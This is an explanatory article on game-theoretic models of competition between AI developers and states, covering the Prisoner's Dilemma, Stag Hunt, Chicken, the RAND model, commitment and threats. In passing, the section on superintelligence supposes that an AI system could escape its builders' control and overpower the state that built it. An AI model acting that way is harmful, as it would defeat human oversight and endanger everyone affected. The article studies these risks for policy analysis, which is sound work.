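# One-shot and repeated game models of competition between AI developers

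## What a game model of an AI race contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For about a decade, economists, political scientists and AI researchers have used it to study competition between the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems. Their main worry is a race in which each developer skimps on safety because it expects its rivals to do the same.

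Two developers might each have a new model almost ready for release. Either could release it now or spend another six months testing it and fixing the problems found. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count the willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development, but they acknowledge that delay takes money and staff. It may also forfeit the first-mover advantage, which is what a developer gains by reaching an important technology before its rival, such as customers who then find it troublesome to switch, or early access to scarce hardware and researchers. That advantage may be small, because latecomers can free-ride on the front-runner's research. Askell and colleagues grant that developers have less reason to trade safety for speed where being first is worth little.

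### Players, actions and payoffs

A game model of this situation needs a list of players (here the two developers), the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every case that could arise. A payoff is a number that stands for how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. In the simplest version each developer has two actions. It can race, which means developing at full speed with less safety work, or it can hold back, which means developing more slowly with more of it. Two actions each make four possible cases:

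| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where they illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of several games that writers have proposed as a model of the AI race.

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B's position is the same, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

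Many games have no dominant strategy, and the usual tool for analyzing them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the table, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because A can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, because a developer that holds back alone drops from 1 to 0. If only one developer races, the other can gain by racing too. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both developers would be better off under mutual restraint. Other games have two or more equilibria, and the concept alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

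Only the order of the numbers in the table matters, so replacing 3 with 300 would not change the reasoning. Their sizes matter once chance is involved, because a player then has to compare expected payoffs, calculated by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding the results. Suppose holding back gives a certain payoff of 2, while racing gives a 90 per cent chance of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the disaster counts as a loss of 50, racing has an expected payoff of 9 − 5 = 4, which is better than holding back. If it counts as a loss of 100, the expected payoff is 9 − 10 = −1, and holding back is better. Two developers who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about what to do because one dreads the disaster more. Nobody has good measurements of these quantities, so a race model is usually more reliable for predicting whether a change makes players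 more or less likely to race than for predicting the exact point at which they switch.

The published models differ in their players, choices and payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. They compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military-relevant tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives one payoff and the other country receives another. If either accelerates, the technology is riskier, which lowers both payoffs. Other models allow more than two choices. UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, describes a working paper in which Ethan Bueno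 de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn let each company divide its resources between speed and safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a full pause) to one.

### One-shot, repeated and dynamic games

In a one-shot game, each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The basic RAND game is one-shot because each country sets its policy at the outset and cannot change it later. The countries can choose at different times, as long as neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Fudenberg and Koh also classify the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors as one-shot, because the companies in it decide once and for all.

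A repeated game is the same game played over many rounds, with past play visible and nothing else carried over. *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali 2011), a set of university lecture notes, defines the history at any round as everything every player did in earlier rounds, and a strategy as a complete plan that assigns an action to each possible history. "Hold back, but race in any year after the other developer raced" is a strategy in this sense. It would not be possible in a one-shot game, where a strategy is just an action. Ali also points out that in an infinitely repeated game, the game that remains after any history is strategically identical to the original. For AI, this would mean that a developer that raced last year could have a worse reputation this year but would not have a head start.

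Repeated games assume that every round is the same, which is hard to believe of a technology in which each system builds on the last. In a dynamic game, something accumulates, such as a lead in capability, so later rounds differ from earlier ones. Textbooks often use the term more broadly, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts repeated games as a special kind of dynamic game. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, each with a capability equal to the sum of its past speeds, and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the capability of a company racing at full speed. Once the leading company's capability passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

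An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each company's safety grows by 0.6 units a year, whether or not it races, and its capability grows by 1 unit a year while it races. Both start at zero. After two years of racing, capability is 2 and safety is 1.2, a gap of 0.8. If both companies then pause, safety takes sixteen months (0.8 ÷ 0.6 years) to catch up, and the risk of disaster persists until it does, though it may shrink. In a repeated game, by contrast, companies that stopped racing after two years would be in the same position as at the start.

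Some games called "repeated" belong with the dynamic ones. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves them one and a half. The player who has moved further when the race stops wins 100 units of experimental money. Leads carry over from round to round. A player who chooses unsafe while the other chooses safe gains half a step, and the other player can recover it only by choosing unsafe in a later round when the leader chooses safe.

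A single round of the same game can be badly misleading because it leaves out the risk of losing everything at the end of the race. In one round, an unsafe choice earns 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one, so unsafe development is dominant. Each player even earns more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, 2 rather than 1, which is the reverse of the table above. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same set-up with companies as the players, a company's unsafe choices build up a private risk over the whole race. If the final draw goes against the company, it loses the prize and everything it earned on the way.

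### The discount factor

In a game with more than one round, players must weigh payoffs now against payoffs later. They do this with a discount factor, usually written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The round after that has weight δ², and so on. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2 ÷ (1 − δ).

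Players may care less about the next round because they are impatient or because they doubt there will be one. Ali allows either reading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the mathematics hardly changes between them. When both apply, the discount factor is the weight a player gives to a guaranteed payoff in the next round multiplied by the probability that the round happens. Suppose a developer would give a guaranteed payoff next year a weight of 0.95 and sees an 80 per cent chance that the race will still be on by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The steady payoff of 2 is then worth 2 ÷ 0.24, a little over 8, compared with 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 if the developer were sure the race would continue.

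Future payoffs have lost four fifths of their value, even though the developer is as patient as before. So a government or company that plans decades ahead may still act short-sightedly if it expects the contest to end soon. As the discount factor approaches zero, a repeated game turns into a one-shot game.

Players in the laboratory race just described face this kind of uncertainty about which round will be the last. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players can expect nine rounds on average.

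### What the choice of model decides

In a one-shot game, B cannot reward A for delaying a release or punish it for rushing one, because B never moves again after learning what A did. A reputation for keeping promises has no value for the same reason. Reciprocity and reputation are among the most familiar causes of restraint between rivals, and a one-shot model excludes both by assumption. When such a model predicts a race, the prediction depends partly on that assumption.

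The omission matters most where rivals face each other year after year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defence budgets of military rivals and the prices of two competing firms as cases that a repeated game fits better than a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and both closely resemble the AI race. Abraham and colleagues analyse both versions. In their one-shot game, the outcome depends on whether the risk of accelerating outweighs the gain from a better chance of being first. When the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, the outcome also depends on the returns each country earns along the way and on the threat of retaliation. Restraint can then be an equilibrium even in cases where it is not one in the one-shot game, provided the players care enough about the future (the general result is known as the folk theorem).

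A repeated model gets this result from two assumptions of its own. One is that rivals can observe each other. A product launch is public, but a training run inside a company, or a decision to drop a round of tests, may stay hidden for months. Abraham and colleagues note that punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating. If players never found out what the others had done, they could no more reciprocate in a repeated game than in a one-shot game. Fudenberg and Koh model an intermediate case, in which a company's internal progress becomes visible after a fixed lag. They find that a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a company that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

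The other assumption is that the rivals will compete again. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite finishing line speculative, and suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. The record so far fits both views, because we would expect a long run of releases, each a little better than the last, whether or not there is a finishing line.

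Dynamic models represent the technology most realistically, but they need more assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh have to specify how profits grow with capability and how danger grows with the gap between capability and safety, and they choose their profit formula partly to keep the analysis manageable. This makes a failed prediction hard to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fault could lie in the theory of how players reason, in the game the modeller wrote down, or in the account of how the game relates to the world.

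### Companies and states as players

Some of these models are about companies and others are about states, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Askell and colleagues write about companies and mostly treat them as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this is true, but use it as a kind of worst case because a company's other motives will usually favour caution. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that companies maximise profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. They point out that any concern for the harm to society would make restraint easier to support.

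Abraham and colleagues leave out individual companies' tactics and assume that governments steer the companies. This changes the payoffs, because a country that comes first may gain military advantage and geopolitical leverage, which a company would not count as profit. A government could also lose its population, and by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning that should make it more cautious than a company. It is unclear which effect is larger. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China.

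Companies and states also have different actions available. A company can ask its government for a rule that binds both it and its competitors, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests, as UChicago News reports, that some companies may support regulation for this reason. Two rival states have no government above them that could impose such a rule. A state may also contain several AI companies. The same working paper finds that as more companies enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so companies within a state may race each other regardless of what the state agrees with its rival.

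## Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as models of the race

The two developers deciding whether to delay a release were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the same four payoffs are ordered differently, each developer may want to copy the other, or to do the opposite of what the other does. A remedy that works in one of these games can be useless in another. Writers on AI disagree about which order is right, mostly because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much one developer's restraint would do to prevent it.

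### Four games and their equilibria

Game theorists label the payoffs with four letters. T, for temptation, is what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back. R, for reward, is what each gets when both hold back, and P, for punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a developer that holds back while its rival races.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
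|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Hold back | Either one races and the other holds back; one mixed equilibrium |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back; both race; one mixed equilibrium |

A developer that expects its rival to hold back compares T with R, and one that expects its rival to race compares P with S. In a mixed equilibrium, each developer chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions.

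Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the Prisoner's Dilemma at RAND in 1950. In Deadlock, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players race in equilibrium, but they prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so a treaty would leave them worse off. A single round of the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a Deadlock, but the whole race may not be, because a final draw can wipe out players' earnings. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they keep their earnings. If the chance of losing them is more than about 13 per cent, both players would do better by choosing safe development.

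Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied it alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma in "The Game of Chicken" (1966). For AI developers, the equivalent of a crash would be a race so reckless that each would rather have let the other win. Each wants to race if the other will give way, but the payoffs do not determine which of them should give way, so players of Chicken try to commit to racing before the other can.

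In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In an AI race of this kind, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both developers, but a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay in the Yale Review of International Studies that sorts AI races into four games, mistakenly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt. The mistake matters because developers would not need to trust each other if cooperation were dominant.

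One industry can contain several of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game-theoretic safety scenarios, models capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would most prefer to accelerate while the rival state keeps to the limits. The scenario is a Prisoner's Dilemma because that preference is built into it. A model that derives the preference instead of assuming it can be more informative.

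### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues build their payoffs from four quantities. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back is first with probability x, which is less than a half. Finally, if either country races, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. The cost covers misuse, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers. The four payoffs are then:

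- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other country does. The chance rises from 0.5 to 1 − x against a rival that holds back, and from x to 0.5 against one that races. Being first rather than second is worth A − B, so the expected gain from racing is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The payoff differences are T − R = g − c and P − S = g. If g is greater than c, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is greater than g, each country does best to match its rival's choice, and the game is a Stag Hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game).

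They give no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. Racing adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth 8 more than second place, so g is 2. With a cost of 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a cost of 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which make it a Stag Hunt.

Making the race more dangerous therefore lowers both countries' payoffs without changing what they do, as long as the cost stays below 2. Once the cost passes 2, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but at first a country must be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose the cost is 3 and a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back has an expected payoff of 6p + 1(1 − p) and racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 3(1 − p). These are equal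 at p = 2/3, so the country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its rival. In general the necessary confidence is g ÷ c, which is 95 per cent at a cost of 2.1 and 10 per cent at a cost of 20.

The RAND model cannot become Chicken, however large the cost. In Chicken, a player prefers to hold back when the other races, so S is greater than P. In the RAND model, g is positive and P − S always equals g, because one racer does as much damage as two. Once one country races, both incur the cost c whether or not the second does.

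Abraham and colleagues list conditions for Chicken in an appendix but consider them generally unrealistic. The slower country would have to be more likely to win, and either second place would have to be worth more than first or the cost would have to be negative. Making second place worth more than first would not produce Chicken. If x is above 0.5 and B is above A, then g is the product of two negative numbers, so it is positive and racing is still the better reply to racing.

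### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which two racing countries might create more risk than one, but they do not work it out. Suppose both countries lose c1 if one of them races and c2 if both do. The payoffs R, T and S are as before, with c1 in place of c, and P becomes 0.5A + 0.5B − c2.

A country still gains g by racing, but its racing adds harm of c1 if its rival is holding back and c2 − c1 if its rival is already racing. The game is Chicken exactly when c1 < g < c2 − c1, because each country then does better by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races.

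With A, B and x as before, g is still 2. Suppose one racer costs each country 1 and two racers cost each country 5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each country gets its highest payoff, 7, by racing alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it gets 3 by holding back and only 1 by racing. The pure equilibria are the two cells in which exactly one country races. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the rival races. Racing then has an expected payoff of 7(1 − q) + 1q = 7 − 6q, and holding back has an expected payoff of 6(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 3q. These are equal when q is 1/3. If both countries race with that probability, both race 1/9 of the time, both hold back 4/9 of the time, and exactly one races the remaining 4/9 of the time. Each country's expected payoff is 5, less than the 6 it would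 get if both held back.

The costs of one racer and of two determine which game the countries are playing:

| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

In the last row, each racer adds more harm than it gains, whether it comes first or second. Holding back is then the dominant strategy, and game theorists call the game Harmony.

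In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a larger loss from both countries racing makes each less likely to race. If that loss rises from 5 to 11, each country's probability of racing falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and the probability that both race falls from 1/9 to 1/81. Neither probability reaches zero, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would race. In the two pure equilibria, the same increase does not change behaviour, because one country races and the other already holds back.

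The AI race can meet the conditions for Chicken only if two racers do more than twice the harm of one, because otherwise g cannot fit between c1 and c2 − c1. The rivalry itself therefore has to add to the danger. If each racing developer merely had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk with two racers would be 19 per cent, slightly less than double. A developer with a comfortable lead might still run its safety tests, for example, and drop them only when a rival is close behind. Two racing states might also go to war, which they would not have done if one had conceded the race.

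*A Theory of International AI Coordination* assumes that harm is most likely when both sides race. In its numerical example of Chicken, a side receives 4.1 for racing alone (T), 3.6 if both cooperate (R), −0.9 for cooperating while the other races (S) and −4 if both race (P). The paper suggests that the game could describe two states that have each developed a superintelligent system but not yet released it, and do not know whether it will be harmful. It argues that Chicken is likely to be rare in technology development, because the game describes a single instant and developers have continuing opportunities to coordinate. This is a good reason to doubt a one-shot version of the game, but a weaker reason to doubt the payoffs, since developers could face a Chicken-like choice repeatedly.

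### The dispute over the Prisoner's Dilemma

Public argument about the AI race has mostly concerned the other two games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from two writers who think a treaty is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because a state could break out of the agreement too easily. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide, since a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back while a rival secretly built AGI would have nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the case for restraint fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

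The post tests that figure with a simple model of two players, who could be the United States and China or two companies. A player that wins the race to build the technology and keeps control of its AI gets W, and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control with probability q, and then both get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are R = 0 for each player if neither builds, T = (1 − q)W + qD for a player that builds alone, S = −(1 − q)W + qD for a player that holds back while the other builds, and P = qD for each player if both build.

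P is greater than S as long as q is below 1, so which game it is depends on whether T is greater than R. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma if q is below W ÷ (W + |D|) and a Stag Hunt if q is above it. This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 20 per cent and still disagree about the game. Let W be 10:

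| | Catastrophe = −10 | Catastrophe = −90 |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (race alone) | 6 | −10 |
| **R** (both hold back) | 0 | 0 |
| **P** (both race) | −2 | −18 |
| **S** (hold back alone) | −10 | −26 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

Ash did not publish a payoff table, but a threshold well above 50 per cent would require a catastrophe to be less bad than victory is good. In the left-hand column, a catastrophe is also no worse than losing to a rival whose AI works as intended. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats catastrophe as a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction, and describes "nine times as bad" as a conservative figure. Grace (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without this model in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish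 developer.

This is the RAND model in a different notation, with (1 − q)W as the expected gain from racing and q|D| as the expected loss. The confidence a player needs in the rival is again the gain divided by the loss. In the right-hand column it is 8 ÷ 18, or 44 per cent. At a risk of 12 per cent it would be 81 per cent, and at the threshold of 10 per cent a player would need to be certain. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and infers that cooperation with China should be possible by the company heads' own estimates. But if they think catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk close to 10 per cent supports an agreement only if they are almost certain that the other side will cooperate.

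Ash's fear of losing also matters more than the post suggests. The payoff from losing does not affect the threshold, because a player that expects mutual restraint is not worried about losing, but a player that is unsure of its rival is. If losing is −30 instead of −10 and everything else in the right-hand column stays the same, the game is still a Stag Hunt, but the confidence in its rival's restraint that a player needs before choosing restraint itself rises from 44 to 62 per cent. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out of an agreement and the fear that others will act on it. Only the incentive makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the fear alone is enough to start a race in a Stag Hunt.

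Readers of the post questioned its payoffs. One suggested that, for someone who values control of the whole long-run future, victory might be at least as good as doom is bad. The same reader pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will help them escape ageing and death has a large personal stake in building it quickly. If the gain from winning also exceeds the harm from losing, the game becomes a Deadlock at very low levels of risk. Another reader proposed a "Doomsday" game in which any attempt to build kills everyone. In the post's model that happens only when q is 1, but its author replied that more cases would favour restraint if the loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe.

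The effect can be large enough to change the game. Suppose each system built has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, valued at −90. With two builders the risk is 36 per cent and P falls from −18 to −32.4, while S stays at −26, so holding back is now better even against a racing rival. The game changes from Stag Hunt to Harmony rather than Chicken because the second builder still adds less risk than the first.

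*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes almost the opposite view. It argues that in a nuclear standoff, waiting preserves the peace. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π, brings destruction D if it fails, and lowers the attacker's payoff by I in either case. The strike is worth launching only if the prize is at least (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, so a more destructive war requires a bigger prize. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a player that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the harm a catastrophe would do has no effect on the decision, and even the prospect of extinction would deter nobody.

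In the RAND model, the size of the harm likewise stops affecting a country's choice once its rival is racing. But Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that might hold back, in which case a country's own restraint does prevent the harm. Greater fear of catastrophe favours an agreement only if a country believes that its own restraint, or its rival's response to it, will make catastrophe less likely.

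### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for states racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is self-defeating. ASI is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

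Three dangers reduce T, the payoff from racing alone to build ASI. First, a rival that understood what was coming would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. Second, a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control. ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Third, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy. If these dangers make T lower than R, the payoff when both states hold back, a state that expects restraint from its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt.

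Their example shows why trust is the difficulty. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling ASI if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance of China building ASI if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance as equal to extinction. A state that cares only about survival would build, since building carries a 10 per cent risk and holding back a 20 per cent risk. It would hold back if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, even if it were no more altruistic or afraid of ASI than before.

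Their payoff table does not match this argument. Read in the usual order, it gives a state 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating against a defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation would be dominant. Their text describes the game with the 2 and the 0 swapped, so that R, T, P and S are 10, 2, 1 and 0. In that game, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival's probability of cooperating is more than 1/9.

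They conclude from low thresholds of this kind that verification of a treaty could be far from perfect, and add that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. That holds in the RAND model when the cost rises and the gain stays fixed, but not in every Stag Hunt. In the one with R, T, P and S of 6, 5, 3 and 1, a state must be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint. If P and S both fall by 100, mutual racing becomes vastly worse than mutual restraint, but the threshold stays at two-thirds. The necessary confidence falls if racing alone becomes worse compared with mutual restraint, or if a state has less to gain by joining a race that its rival has started. Anyone arguing for weak verification therefore has to show that even a lone ASI project would be extremely dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman claim, or that a state would lose little by staying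 out of its rival's race.

Arms-control treaties are rare even where both sides would benefit. Following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Katzke and Futerman argue that this is because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for a technology whose civilian and military uses look alike and which is already part of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They think ASI is different, since a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would yet depend on it. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on smaller or widely scattered clusters of chips. It would also be harder to distinguish an ASI project from commercial AI development if companies approached ASI through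 the same training runs that produced their commercial models.

### When one side is ahead

The games so far treat the two players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lets one state be ahead of the other. Each state can pause or race towards superintelligence, and a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The paper bases that figure loosely on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control gives both states a payoff of −C. If the winner takes the whole prize, losing to a state that keeps control is worth 0.

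The size of the cost C again determines which game the states play. For two equally capable states with fairly good information about what it takes to win, the payoff formula in the paper's appendix gives two thresholds. When C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. A smaller prize for winning lowers the first threshold. If a safe loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium when C reaches about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect.

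Chicken does not appear between equals in this model, because only the winner's safety matters. If one state races and the other pauses, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent, and a second racer raises it only to 15 per cent. A big enough lead produces an outcome that looks like Chicken. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states went at the same pace. Once the cost is above about 1.4, it prefers to pause even against a racing rival, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it races, so it keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those figures the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader is always the one that gives way here, while in Chicken either player could.

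Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more realistic, citing signs that people take the danger more seriously. These include the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures; a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity; and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These signs are reasonable evidence that the perceived danger has risen, but they do not show that it has passed any threshold in the model. The pollsters did not ask anyone to compare a catastrophe with the value of winning, and a government can set up an institute and keep racing.

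A rise in average concern may not be enough either. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to later work. Abraham and colleagues likewise use the same c for both sides. Suppose one of two equally capable states puts the cost at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would join a mutual pause, but 5 is below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone, so the less worried state's decision to race leads both to race.

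## Commitment and threats in Chicken

In the earlier example of Chicken, a country gets 7 by racing alone, 6 if both hold back, 3 by holding back alone and 1 if both race. It can secure the 7 if it makes itself unable to hold back and its rival finds out in time.

### Winning by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers often gain by limiting their own freedom. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says he will pay no more. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then leave him worse off than walking away, because he would gain $3,999 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the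 sale.

In Chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by removing the steering wheel in view of the other driver. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a textbook chapter, explains that this turns a one-stage game into a two-stage game, and that a commitment works only if it is observable and irreversible. Suppose country A moves first and country B sees its choice. If A races, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B holds back. If A holds back, B gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back, so B races. A therefore races and gets 7, and B gets 3.

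B could try to prevent this by vowing to race no matter what A does. If A believed the vow, it would hold back, and neither country could then gain by changing its plan, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But the vow is not credible, because once A had raced, B would be worse off keeping it. Game theorists rule out such cases by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which threats and promises would be worth carrying out at every point the game could reach.

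Moving first has quite different effects in the other two games, here with the payoffs from the earlier examples:

| Game | Reply to racing | Reply to restraint | First mover's choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Hold back | Race | Race | 7, 3 |
| Stag Hunt | Race | Hold back | Hold back | 6, 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race | Race | 5, 5 |

A developer that can commit publicly should therefore commit to racing in Chicken and to restraint in a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment is useless because the rival races either way.

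### Threats that leave something to chance

A developer may want to protect mutual restraint rather than win. The obvious threat is to race if the rival does, but carrying it out would reduce the threatener's payoff from 3 to 1. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener creates a risk of a disaster that neither side would choose at the time, rather than promising to bring it about.

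Suppose that if B races, A will end up racing too with probability r. B's expected payoff from racing is then 7(1 − r) + 1r = 7 − 6r, compared with 6 from mutual restraint, so any r above 1/6 deters B. If B races anyway, a risk of 1/6 lowers A's expected payoff by only a third of a point, while a certain race lowers it by 2 points. Threatening a small risk is therefore more credible than threatening a certain race, and it may be enough to deter B. If mutual racing reduced each country's payoff by 11 points instead of 5, any risk above 1/12 would deter B.

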